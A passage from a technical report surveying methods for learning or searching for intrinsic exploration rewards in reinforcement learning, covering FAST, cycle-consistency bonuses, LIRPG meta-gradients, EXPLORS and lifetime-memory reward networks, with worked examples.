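where SD is a standard deviation. (In the workshop version, Alet and colleagues describe the last term as the uncertainty in the program's own mean.) Suppose that the top programs have covered 200 cells on average by some point, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the new program's is 10. The test then ends if the new program has covered 150 cells or fewer. Testing good programs early helps here too, because it raises the bar for all later ones.

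The search ran for 10 hours on 32 GPUs (about 13 GPU-days), or roughly 44 seconds of GPU time per program. This was possible only because lifetimes in the grid world are short.

*Effective, interpretable algorithms for curiosity automatically discovered by evolutionary search*, a companion paper by the same four researchers (Schneider, Alet and colleagues), describes this procedure as evolutionary search, which is slightly misleading. Evolution inspired the procedure, but the computer enumerates programs and tests them in a clever order, without a population, mutation or crossover.

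### What FAST pays for

Most of the 26,000 programs performed about equally poorly, and the differences among them were mostly noise. About 130 programs (0.5%) were clearly better. Of the 16 best, 13 were variants of one short program and the other 3 of a more complicated one. The 13 variants shouldn't count as separate discoveries, since the duplicate test removes only programs with identical outputs.

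Alet and colleagues named the shorter program Fast Action-Space Transition, or FAST. (In the workshop version it was just "Top".) It uses five operations and a single network N, which learns to predict the agent's action from the state. The bonus is the distance between the network's outputs for two successive states:

i = ‖ N(s′) − N(s) ‖.

In the best-scoring version, N learns to predict the action a from s′, the state the action led to. Other versions use s, the state in which the agent took the action. A network that predicts actions from s in effect imitates the agent's policy, which the program can't access directly in PPO. FAST rewards the agent for moving between states where this imitation predicts different actions.

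For example, suppose N outputs one score each for forward, left and right, and a higher score means a more likely action. If the scores are (2, 0, 0) in one cell and (0, 2, 0) in the next, the bonus for stepping from one to the other is √(2² + 2²), about 2.83. If the scores are the same in both cells, the bonus is zero, even if the agent takes different actions there. Alet and colleagues stress this point because FAST is easy to misread as a reward for changing actions. VentureBeat's *MIT presents AI frameworks that compress models and encourage agents to explore* described it as a reward for visiting new places where the agent has a greater chance of making a move, which doesn't match the formula either.

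Schneider and colleagues suggest that this encourages exploration in two phases. In an unfamiliar region, N has had little training, so its outputs vary erratically from state to state, which earns the agent a bonus. Once N has learned the region, the agent still earns a bonus for moving between places that call for different actions. They present this explanation as a guess and report no experiment that separates the phases.

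It may also have helped that the bonus is zero when the image stays the same (s′ = s), such as when the agent walks into a wall. To keep getting the bonus, the agent has to keep changing what it sees, which probably helps a lot with covering many cells in an empty room.

### The cycle-consistency program

The more complicated program has three networks, and Alet and colleagues thank a colleague, Chris Lu, for working out what it might be computing. One network, c, keeps its random weights and turns each state into a fixed code of 32 numbers, as in RND. The other two, f and b, learn. The bonus is

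i = ‖ b(f(s)) − b(f(s′)) ‖.

Gradient descent trains f and b together so that b(f(s)) matches c(s). It also trains b alone so that b(f(s′)) matches f(s).

Suppose that both kinds of training succeed perfectly. Then b(f(s)) = c(s) for every state, including the next state s′, so b(f(s′)) = c(s′). But b(f(s′)) also equals f(s), so f(s) = c(s′). This means that f has learned to predict the next state's code from the current state, and b has learned to recover the current state's code from the next state's code. Applying f and then b therefore returns the current state's code. Researchers who train networks to translate images from one style to another call this cycle-consistency, which is where the program gets its name.

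The bonus doesn't disappear when training succeeds. If e(s) is the error that remains, so that b(f(s)) = c(s) + e(s), the formula becomes

i = ‖ [c(s) − c(s′)] + [e(s) − e(s′)] ‖.

The errors e are larger in places the agent has rarely visited and shrink with experience, as in the prediction-error bonuses people had designed. The difference between the two codes is present from the start and never shrinks, so it rewards the agent for moving to a state that looks very different from the last one, however often it has done so. Like FAST, this bonus is zero when nothing changes. It would also presumably keep rewarding an agent that watches a television showing static, because two random pictures have different codes no matter how long the networks train.

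Alet and colleagues conjecture that nobody had proposed FAST because it looked too simple to work, and that the cycle-consistency program was too hard for a person to design. A later section examines how new either program is. They value programs over network weights partly because people can read them, but a readable program can still take work to understand. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, Schneider said that to understand the code, "we had to reason through each variable and operation".

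In the grid world, the selected programs did better than the three published bonuses, of which RND scored highest and disagreement lowest. This is weak evidence that they are better in general, because the search chose them for their scores in that same grid world. Picking the best 16 of 26,000 programs on a few trials each also favours programs that got lucky. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports the same problem in a search over reward weights, where all three finalists of one search method scored lower when retested with new random seeds. The gap between the top 0.5% and everything else is too large to be explained by luck, but the order within the top group may not be.

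### Combining curiosity with the task

A bonus that works well on its own in an empty room can be harmful once there is a goal. Schneider and colleagues found that agents trained only on curiosity did very poorly at lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and acrobot, where it has to swing up a jointed arm. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the bonuses, so a purely curious agent has an incentive to avoid the goal.

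Alet and colleagues therefore also searched for a reward combiner. They tested 2,500 candidates of up to five operations in lunar lander, this time scoring them on the task. The bonus in these tests was the best one from a preliminary search over 16,000 programs, a variant of RND that trains several predictor networks instead of one. The winning combiner was

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r] / (1 + i).

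It's easier to read once one knows that the list of building blocks included a weighted average. For a positive bonus i, the weight on the bonus is (1 + i − t/T)/(1 + i) and the weight on the task's reward is (t/T)/(1 + i), and the two always add up to 1. As the lifetime goes on, weight moves steadily from the bonus to the task. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the results are:

| Fraction of lifetime, t/T | Weight on bonus | Weight on task reward | r̂ if r = 1 | r̂ if r = 0 |
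|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.305 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.009 |

The bonus program outputs 0.1 in every row, as if the agent had learned nothing about its surroundings. But in a step without task reward, the reward PPO receives falls from 0.100 to 0.009, so curiosity fades by construction, whether or not the agent has become familiar with its environment. This built-in fading complements a bonus like the cycle-consistency program's, which doesn't fade by itself.

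The weight on the bonus fades to near zero only if the bonus is small. At the end of the lifetime, the weight is i/(1 + i). With i = 2 that is two thirds, so in a step without task reward PPO still receives 1.333, down from 2 at the beginning. Schneider and colleagues accordingly say that the combiner ends up close to pure task reward if the bonus has become small by then.

The schedule has two other drawbacks. The weight on the task's reward starts at zero, so an agent that happens to reach the goal in its first few steps learns almost nothing from it. The combiner also stretches the same schedule over any lifetime. In the previous section's ten-box example, a bonus for opening boxes helped over 20 pulls but not over 5. Unlike a fixed bonus, the combiner takes the lifetime's length as an input, but it would still start a five-pull lifetime with pure curiosity.

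Alet and colleagues used this combiner in all their later tests on tasks with extrinsic reward, although they had selected it with a different bonus program. They left searching for the combiner and bonus program together to future work. Because they used this combiner, lunar lander wasn't an entirely new environment when they tested the programs from the grid world on it. In the paper, those programs match or beat the published bonuses on five tasks. MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms* reported without qualification that they beat human-designed algorithms, though the paper claims this only for acrobot and the grid world.

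### A reimplementation, and later searches

Nobody seems to have rerun the search. The closest thing to a replication is *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), which tested new implementations of FAST and the cycle-consistency program against RND, plain PPO and a simplified version of BYOL-Explore, another hand-designed prediction-error bonus. It trained 30 agents with each method for 500,000 steps in each of two environments. It added the bonus to the task reward with a tuned weight instead of using the combiner.

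One environment was an empty 16 × 16 grid with a goal in the far corner, similar to the one Alet and colleagues used for their search. Both programs did about as well there as the hand-designed bonuses and scored higher on average than RND and plain PPO, but the confidence intervals of all methods overlapped. In maps of the paths taken by each method's best 15 agents, FAST covered more of the grid than plain PPO or the hand-designed bonuses, while the cycle-consistency program covered only slightly more than plain PPO.

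The other environment, deep sea, is a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, and every step to the right carries a small penalty. The agent reaches the treasure only if it moves right ten times in a row, which happens by chance once in 1,024 attempts. RND and BYOL-Explore did better than plain PPO here. The cycle-consistency program did about as well as plain PPO, and FAST also did badly compared with the hand-designed bonuses.

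ICLR Blogposts attribute this to the bonuses not shrinking. In both environments, the bonuses from FAST and the cycle-consistency program rose during training, although an exploration bonus should fall. This is consistent with the formulas. The code distance in the cycle-consistency bonus never shrinks, so nothing drives the bonus toward zero. The FAST bonus can grow as the agent becomes more confident in its choice of action. In the numerical example above, scores of (2, 0, 0) give the preferred action a probability of about 79%. Raising that probability to 96% requires scores about twice as far apart, which doubles the bonus for the same step from 2.83 to 5.66.

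This flaw would hardly have shown up in the search, which evaluated programs over lifetimes of 2,500 steps, whereas the agents in the reimplementation trained for 200 times as long. The combiner might also have masked the flaw, but according to ICLR Blogposts, it probably wouldn't have helped much, because the measured bonuses weren't small enough for it to fade them out.

These results are inconclusive. In the cycle-consistency program, the training loss of f kept rising when it should have fallen, and according to the post, the code may contain a bug. When consulted, Alet and colleagues suggested a simpler version of the program. It trains one network to predict the random code of the next state and another to predict that of the previous state, and rewards the agent with the sum of their errors. This bonus shrank during training, and in deep sea it beat plain PPO and performed comparably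 to the hand-designed bonuses. But it improved by becoming more conventional, since it is now an ordinary prediction-error bonus with a second prediction added.

Recent work has mostly changed what the computer searches over. Metoyer cites Alet and colleagues but searches over twelve numbers in a fixed formula instead of programs, which makes the winning reward much easier to interpret but rules out any unfamiliar kind of bonus. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the code of several parts of a learning algorithm, including the part that computes exploration bonuses. They too screen candidates with a short training run, in this case 50,000 steps, and give only the finalists three runs of a million steps each, which cut the compute to about a fifteenth. Their winning programs repeatedly used losses less sensitive to outliers, learning targets that change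 as training progresses, and running statistics, none of which is an exploration bonus.

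## Learning a reward by differentiating through the agent's updates

A program search gets a single score for each candidate, and the score doesn't show how to improve the program. If the reward is a neural network and the agent learns by gradient steps, the meta-gradient provides this information. It is the derivative of the agent's later extrinsic success with respect to the network's weights.

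The gradient method that Sorg and colleagues proposed in 2010 differentiated only through an agent's planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived a method that differentiates through the learning updates of a policy-gradient agent. They called it LIRPG, for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient".

### The chain rule through one update

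Let θ stand for the policy's weights, as before, and w for the weights of a second network that computes the intrinsic reward r_w(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The agent first acts for a while and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on both rewards together:

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J_both(θ),

where α is the learning rate and J_both is the expected return when each step pays the extrinsic reward plus λ · r_w(s, a). The constant λ sets the weight of the intrinsic reward.

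The outer loop judges the new policy by its extrinsic return alone, J_ex(θ′). The reward weights w don't appear in J_ex, but they influenced the step that produced θ′, so the chain rule gives

∇w J_ex(θ′) = ∇θ′ J_ex(θ′) · ∇w θ′.

The first factor is the usual policy gradient, taken at the new policy: how would a small change in the policy change the extrinsic return? The second factor is the effect of the reward on the policy step. The extrinsic reward drops out of it, because it doesn't depend on w. For an action a_t taken in state s_t, what remains is

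∇w θ′ = α λ · [∇w r_w(s_t, a_t) + γ ∇w r_w(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + …] · ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t).

LIRPG then moves w a small step in the direction of the product. In effect, this raises the intrinsic reward for an action if making that action more likely changes the policy's weights in a way that increases extrinsic reward, and lowers it if the change decreases extrinsic reward.

Computing the first factor as written would require new experience with the new policy, which would double the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old batch and multiply each action's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The inner and outer loops therefore alternate within a single lifetime, using the same data, and the reward keeps changing along with the agent.

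### A choice between two levers

In an invented numerical example, an agent chooses between two levers. The first gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The policy has a single weight θ and picks the first lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Since θ starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. The intrinsic rewards for the two levers are u and v, both initially 0. The learning rate and λ are 1.

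The agent's expected reward is p(1 + u) + (1 − p)v. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + u − v), so after one update

θ′ = 0.25 · (1 + u − v),

which is 0.25 at present. Raising u a little would raise θ′ by a quarter as much, and raising v would lower it by the same amount. The new policy picks the first lever with probability 0.562, and the slope of its extrinsic return is 0.562 × 0.438, or about 0.246. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.246 × 0.25 = +0.0615 for u and −0.0615 for v. The outer loop makes the lever that pays more attractive and the other one less so. (Some methods save effort by taking the extrinsic slope at the old policy, where it is 0.25. The result is then ±0.0625.)

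A real agent has to estimate these averages from the levers it happened to pull. If it pulled each of them equally often, the estimate comes out as above. If it pulled only the second lever, every extrinsic return in the batch is zero, so the first factor is zero and neither u nor v changes. The same goes for any batch without a payoff. In the corridor described at the start of this report, where an agent must get twenty moves right, the meta-gradient would be zero on all but one in a trillion attempts. (Many agents also train a critic, a network that estimates the expected return. Its errors can make the gradient nonzero, but they contain no information about where an undiscovered reward is.)

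Better sampling wouldn't help much either. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that the true policy gradient shrinks towards zero as the reward becomes sparser, and this gradient is the first factor of the meta-gradient. LIRPG can help an agent make better use of a reward it already encounters, but a meta-gradient computed through one update can't teach the agent to search for a reward it has never found.

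### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm closely related to the A3C agent that failed in the Doom maze. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. One baseline was A2C trained only on the game's points. The other added a "live bonus" of 0.01 for each step the agent survived, a sensible heuristic in shooting games.

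LIRPG beat plain A2C in all 15 games, by more than 10% in nine of them on a scale normalised by human scores. It also beat the live bonus in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

However, the comparison is biased towards LIRPG. For LIRPG, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four of another weight, and reported the best result for each game. They left plain A2C at its default settings and chose the size of the live bonus on only two games. Picking the best of up to 24 settings favours lucky runs, as it did in Alet and colleagues' search.

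The experiment also provides little evidence about exploration. Zheng and colleagues picked games in which A2C was already known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. They included none of the six games in the table of RND results. The reward network received only the last four video frames, so it had no record of where the agent had been. A count-based bonus needs such a record, and LIRPG could imitate such a bonus only by constantly retraining the reward network.

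It isn't clear which events in the games earned the learned rewards. Zheng and colleagues didn't identify them, and a network can't simply be read like a short program. They froze the reward and policy networks at the end of a good run and let the agent play for another 100,000 steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably from moment to moment, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain buttons. The agent chose actions with a higher average intrinsic reward more often, as one would expect.

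The robot experiments used PPO and five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. To make the tasks harder, Zheng and colleagues accumulated the extrinsic reward and delivered it only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per method. LIRPG used the same settings for all five bodies, which makes this a fairer test than the Atari one. With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG did significantly better than plain PPO on four bodies and worse on the ant. It also beat a live bonus on four bodies and tied with it on the half-cheetah, even though Zheng and colleagues had picked the best of four bonus sizes for each body.

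In a further test, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, while the outer loop still trained that reward on extrinsic returns. Compared with using both rewards, the agents did about as well on three of the five robots, worse on the hopper and better on the half-cheetah. A live bonus alone couldn't have produced these results, because it doesn't encourage a robot to move forward, so the learned reward had evidently encoded the task itself. This looks more like help with credit assignment (working out which of the last 20 actions led to a delayed reward) than like curiosity, since these robots never have to search for their reward.

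### What it costs to look further ahead

The outer loop has to differentiate through many consecutive updates to credit a reward for effects that take longer to appear. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) analyse the difficulties of doing this in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*.

Backpropagation works backwards through the updates and needs the intermediate values of each one, so memory use grows with the number of updates. In the Atari experiments, a run had 625,000 updates, each using 80 steps of experience. So in practice, researchers truncate the calculation to a short window of updates and ignore the reward's effect on earlier ones.

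Truncation biases the meta-gradient. Suppose the agent with the two levers makes two updates and the outer loop evaluates only the final policy. The full meta-gradient for u is then 0.115, but a window of one update yields 0.058 because it omits u's contribution to the first update. The truncated gradient still has the right sign here, but it would have the wrong sign in the earlier example of the ten boxes. There, the bonus for opening boxes lowers the total reward over 5 pulls but nearly doubles it over 20, so an outer loop that counted only the next 5 pulls would remove a bonus that increases reward over the whole lifetime. Exploration usually lowers reward at first and raises it later, so a short window tends to undervalue exploration bonuses in particular.

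A long window can also make the gradient explode, because passing it back through each update multiplies it by a matrix, and these factors compound. If each update stretched the gradient by 10% in some direction, a hundred updates would multiply it by almost 14,000. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports that truncation suppressed such explosions in a related setting. According to the paper, truncation also let its method escape poor solutions that trapped a version given the inner agent's reward, even though the method had to infer that reward from the agent's behaviour.

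There is also an effect that differentiating through the updates misses however long the window is. A reward changes what the agent does, and thereby the data from which it learns next. This is the main purpose of an exploration bonus. Ordinary backpropagation treats the data in each batch as given, so it doesn't credit the reward for leading the agent to informative places. The remedy is an extra term, the sampling correction, which assigns credit for later returns to the earlier policies that collected the data. Vuorio and colleagues point out that most meta-gradient algorithms omit it, LIRPG among them. (For a single update the term is zero, because the agent collected the batch before the reward could influence it. LIRPG's short window excludes the effect anyway.)

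The correction makes the meta-gradient noisier. It involves the probability of every action in a batch, since all of them influenced the update. Its variance therefore grows when the inner agent collects larger batches, even though more data normally reduces noise. Vuorio and colleagues found that with truncated windows, the correction didn't always reduce the bias but did lead to better final solutions. They also compared meta-gradients with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards those that do well. Evolution strategies need little memory however long the lifetime is, but they need more samples as the number of weights grows. The corrected meta-gradient eventually became noisier than evolution strategies. For long lifetimes, none of the methods they tried was good enough to train complex learning rules, although truncated meta-gradients had worked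 in some earlier systems.

Reusing the data, as LIRPG does, also distorts the estimate when batches are small. Suppose the agent with the levers updates after every pull. Evaluating each update on the same pull that produced it gives an average meta-gradient of +0.118 for u and 0 for v, whereas evaluating it on a new pull gives +0.059 for u and −0.0625 for v. The distortion should be much smaller with batches of 80 steps.

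Finally, the agent must learn in a way that has a useful derivative. The greedy learner with the ten boxes ignores them at any bonus below 0.4, so changing the bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't affect its behaviour and the derivative is zero. The bonus would have to jump past 0.4 to show any benefit.

### Recent work with two nested learners

Cho and Tran differentiate through the agent's updates to learn the policy from which exploration starts, while keeping several hand-designed intrinsic rewards fixed. They make one copy of the policy for each intrinsic reward, train each copy for five updates on its own reward alone, and measure how much extrinsic reward it then collects. They differentiate this result through the five updates to improve the original policy, giving more weight to the copies that did better. The original policy becomes a good starting point from which a few steps of exploration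 lead to the task's reward. The copies can explore further than the original policy, so they are more likely to find a reward. Cho and Tran report better results than hierarchical and bonus-based methods on small tasks with rare rewards, but a larger set of intrinsic rewards requires more experience.

Research on "bilevel" reinforcement learning treats the inner and outer loops as one mathematical problem and looks for gradients that take less computation or are more reliable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, places LIRPG in this family, along with the 2010 method of Sorg and colleagues and a 2020 method that adjusts only the weight of a shaping reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies an inner agent whose reward has adjustable parameters and whose objective includes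 a term that favours random behaviour. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the second derivatives that LIRPG-style calculations need over longer windows, and gives reward shaping as an application.

In that application, the outer loop adjusts an added reward so that the optimal policy for the combined reward does well on the real task. LIRPG has a different goal. By Sorg's argument about limited agents, an inner agent that reached the optimal policy would gain nothing from an added reward (or very little, if its objective includes a term that favours random behaviour). For the added reward to help, the outer loop must therefore take learning speed into account or judge the agent in environments other than those it trains in, as *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with an evolutionary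 outer loop.

### Treating the learner as a black box

One way to avoid differentiating through the agent is to treat the reward function as a second agent. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) does this with a recurrent network, which has a memory of the lifetime so far. At each step, the network receives the state, the inner agent's action and its probability, and any extrinsic reward, then outputs an intrinsic reward as its own action. The inner agent, an ordinary PPO agent, learns from these intrinsic rewards alone. The outer loop trains the reward network, also with PPO, to increase the extrinsic reward that the inner agent collects over its lifetime. It treats the inner agent's learning as part of the environment that responds to the reward network's actions.

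This method needs no second derivatives, and the inner agent can use the reward in any way. Although a lifetime in these experiments had only two PPO updates, each update made 64 passes over the data in 16 minibatches, so a meta-gradient would have had to go back through 2,048 gradient steps. The drawback is that the outer loop has to find helpful rewards by trial and error, without using information about how they change the policy. Pappalardo and colleagues expect this to make the learning signal noisier, but they didn't compare their method with meta-gradients directly.

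They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. For each task, they trained the reward network on 50 random positions and tested it on another 50. The agent couldn't observe the goal's position and had to infer it within 4,000 steps. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward. Agents trained on a sparse reward for success made little or no progress. The learned reward worked equally well in the test positions, but not for new kinds of task, as a later section explains.

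The hand-written reward was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the reward network had already learned from many lifetimes on nearly the same task. The result also doesn't show that the black-box method can discover how to search. The network received only the sparse signal in the tests, but during training the outer loop scored it with the detailed hand-written reward, so its training never included long stretches without feedback. Pappalardo and colleagues leave training on only sparse rewards to future work.

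They also tried having the network output an advantage, a direct estimate of how much better an action was than average, instead of a reward. This worked slightly better overall, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing buttons and for the training tasks of a more varied benchmark. A reward may therefore not be the best thing for an outer loop to learn, although it is practical because every standard reinforcement-learning algorithm accepts one.

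### An update rule for any learner

EXPLORS (exploration-guided reward shaping) replaces the real agent with a simpler imaginary one for the purpose of the calculation. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes the method, which he and two colleagues first published in 2022. The agent learns from three rewards added together:

extrinsic reward + R(s, a) + B(s),

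where R is a learned reward and B is a count-based novelty bonus.

To update R, Devidze imagines a learner that stores a separate number for each action in each state and takes one policy-gradient step, looking only one step ahead. The meta-gradient for this learner simplifies to an average, over the states and actions that occur, of

μ(s, a) · A(s, a) · ∇[ R(s, a) − R̄(s) ].

Here μ(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, A(s, a) is the action's extrinsic advantage over the agent's average behaviour in that state, and R̄(s) is the average learned reward there. The rule raises an action's learned reward relative to the alternatives if the action earns more extrinsic reward than they do. For the two levers, it gives +0.125 and −0.125. These have the same signs as LIRPG's meta-gradient of ±0.0625 but are twice as large, because the imaginary learner has one number per lever.

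The formula no longer contains the derivative of the real policy, so the outer loop needs only a record of the agent's actions and the rewards it received. This means the rule also works for a Q-learner. But the rule is exact only for the imaginary learner, and the outer loop still has no signal for training the learned reward until the agent finds some extrinsic reward.

Devidze proves how much this matters for a simplified learner in a corridor. The agent starts with n cells to its right and m to its left, and only the right-hand end pays. The time needed to learn the best policy depends on which rewards are added to the extrinsic one:

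| Added rewards | Steps needed | With n = 20, m = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ on average | at least 524,288 |
| Novelty bonus only | n(n + m + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n + m + 2 | at most 62 |

On its own, the learned reward has the same exponential lower bound as no added reward. The novelty bonus gets the agent to the goal, and the learned reward then makes repeated trips unnecessary.

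Devidze's experiments in a corridor, a set of four rooms and a one-dimensional world with keys supported this. The combination beat either part alone, and in the corridor it did so with both a policy-gradient agent and a Q-learner. In some versions, he added a distraction that gave a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal. With the distraction in the world with keys, the three methods that learned a reward without a novelty bonus did worse than using no added reward, because they reinforced the small reward the agent had found first. One of the three was an adaptation of LIRPG, but it didn't compute the original meta-gradients, so its failure is only indirect evidence about LIRPG. All these environments are also very small.

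EXPLORS gets its exploration from a hand-written novelty bonus. The outer loop trains only R, and the bonus changes only as the visit counts change. The method's success is evidence that novelty is useful to these learners, but the outer loop did not discover the bonus. To discover one, an outer loop would have to credit the bonus for rewards the agent collects many episodes later.

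## Rewards that remember a whole lifetime

In the ten-box example, a bonus for opening new boxes helped over 20 pulls, but a bonus above 1 kept the learner opening boxes after it had found the prize. A reward that depends on the learner's past could avoid this by giving the bonus only until the prize turned up. The average total would then be 15.5 however large the bonus was. LIRPG had little chance of learning such a rule, because its reward network had no record of earlier episodes and its outer loop measured the effect of only one policy update.

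In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues removed both restrictions. They gave the reward network a memory of the agent's whole lifetime and trained it to increase extrinsic reward over that lifetime, across many agents that each started from scratch.

### A reward network with a memory

The reward function is now a recurrent network. Each time the agent reaches a new state, the network receives that state, the action that led there, the extrinsic reward, and whether the episode has ended, and outputs the intrinsic reward. Its memory carries over between episodes, so the intrinsic reward can depend on where the agent went or how much reward an object gave many episodes ago.

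The agent has no such memory. It is an ordinary policy-gradient learner that sees only the current state, and earlier episodes affect it only through its policy's weights. It learns only from the reward network's output, and that network can pass on the extrinsic reward, withhold it or reverse it. The agent updates its policy every 4 to 16 steps, so a change in the reward can change its behavior in the middle of an episode.

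Each lifetime begins with random policy weights and a task drawn from a fixed distribution. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime, so it must store whatever is useful across tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, averaged their meta-gradients, and updated the reward network 200,000 times. With the settings for the first environment below, this comes to about 500 million steps of experience.

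### Crediting what happens later

The outer loop maximises the lifetime return. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, but Zheng and colleagues truncated the meta-gradient after five updates, which cover 20 to 80 steps. Their longest lifetimes can last 500,000 steps.

To make up for some of the resulting bias, they trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V. It receives the same history h as the reward network and predicts how much extrinsic reward the agent will still collect before its lifetime ends. The lifetime return that follows an action at step t is then approximately

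G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_{t+n} + γⁿ V(h_{t+n}).

The first n terms are rewards the agent actually received, and V fills in the rest. V itself learns by moving its prediction at step t towards this estimate. With w for the reward network's weights, as before, the meta-gradient is the average of

G_t · ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t) · ∇w θ_t.

This rule changes the reward so that the last few policy updates make an action more likely in proportion to its expected return over the rest of the lifetime.

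The ten boxes show what V contributes. Take a learner that always chooses the known option, worth 0.4, and an outer loop that looks only one pull ahead. Opening a box yields 0.1 on average, so this outer loop would discourage it. Now add an accurate V. If the box contains the prize, the learner will earn 1 on each of the 19 remaining pulls. If not, it goes back to the known option and earns 7.6. Opening a box is therefore worth

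0.1 × (1 + 19) + 0.9 × (0 + 7.6) = 8.84,

compared with 8 for taking the known option throughout. With only 5 pulls left, the same sum gives 1.94 against 2.0. So the outer loop would pay for opening a box early in life but not near the end, even though its window is one pull long. V needs the history for this, because its prediction depends on whether the learner has found the prize and how many pulls remain.

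The formula also accounts for how a reward can help by leading the agent to informative data, an effect that Vuorio and colleagues pointed out most meta-gradient methods omit. If visiting some place lets the agent learn something useful, later rewards go up, V comes to predict this, and the visit gets credit. The truncation still causes some bias, because the gradient leaves out any effect of a reward on the policy more than five updates later.

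The outer loop also gives less weight to distant rewards than the term "lifetime return" suggests. Zheng and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

### Four small worlds

Zheng and colleagues designed four grid worlds, each with a different regularity for the reward network to learn, and trained a separate reward network for each.

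| Environment | What each new agent must find out | What the reward network can learn over many lifetimes | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where the goal is | There is exactly one goal, and it stays put | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | What objects A, B and C pay | The range of each object's value | 50 | 10 |
| Key-Box | What boxes A, B and C pay | The ranges, and that boxes open only with the key | 5,000 | 100 |
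| Non-stationary ABC | Which of A and C pays at the moment | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | 10 |

They then trained new agents on the finished reward and compared them with agents trained on extrinsic reward alone or with a hand-designed bonus added. They point out that the comparison is unequal, because only the learned reward carries knowledge from earlier lifetimes. Beating a count-based bonus here shows that the reward network learned something useful about these worlds, not that it found a better general-purpose bonus.

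In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in the middle of one of four rooms and has to reach an invisible goal, which ends the episode. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with extrinsic reward or a count-based bonus. Maps of an agent's first 3,000 steps suggest why. The learned reward went to visiting new places until the agent found the goal, and then to returning to the goal instead of exploring.

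The count-based and ICM bonuses also got the agent to explore, but in the maps they kept it exploring after it had found the goal, so it couldn't make full use of its discovery. A count-based bonus for a cell the agent has never entered, for example, is just as high after it finds the goal as before. The reward combiner of Alet and colleagues reduces curiosity on a fixed schedule, whereas the learned reward could respond to the discovery itself. Exploring less after finding the goal is right only because there is never a second goal.

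Random ABC tests a more selective kind of exploration. Reaching any of the three objects ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime, A gets a random value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always went to C would earn 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A once lowers its expected reward by 0.25, since A's average value is 0. But an agent that knows the values of A and C and picks the better object earns 0.396 per episode on average, so it makes up the expected loss within two further episodes.

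The learned reward led agents through this experiment. In the first episode it favoured A. In the second it favoured C if the agent had been to A, and A if the agent had been to C. From the third episode on, it favoured whichever had paid more. The agents came close to a strategy that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand: try A, try C, then stick with the better one. (A slightly better strategy would skip C whenever A pays more than 0.5, which is the most C can pay.)

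The learned reward for going to B was negative throughout, unlike the bonuses people have designed. A new agent doesn't know B's value either, so a count-based bonus would reward a first visit. But B's value can't be above 0 and C's can't be below 0, so knowing B's exact value would never change what the agent should do. The learned reward encouraged the agent to seek information only where it could use it.

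Key-Box adds a key that gives no extrinsic reward itself but that the agent needs to open a box. The agent, key and boxes start in random places in every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states by Zheng and colleagues' count. Agents trained on extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. This may be partly because the three boxes give an average reward of 0 across lifetimes, so a new agent that opens them at random has little incentive to fetch the key. The learned reward included a reward for fetching the key, and agents trained with it explored almost optimally. Like the penalty for thirst that Singh and colleagues found in 2009, rewarding the key makes a necessary step towards the extrinsic reward worthwhile in itself, which is different from curiosity.

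### Preparing for a change

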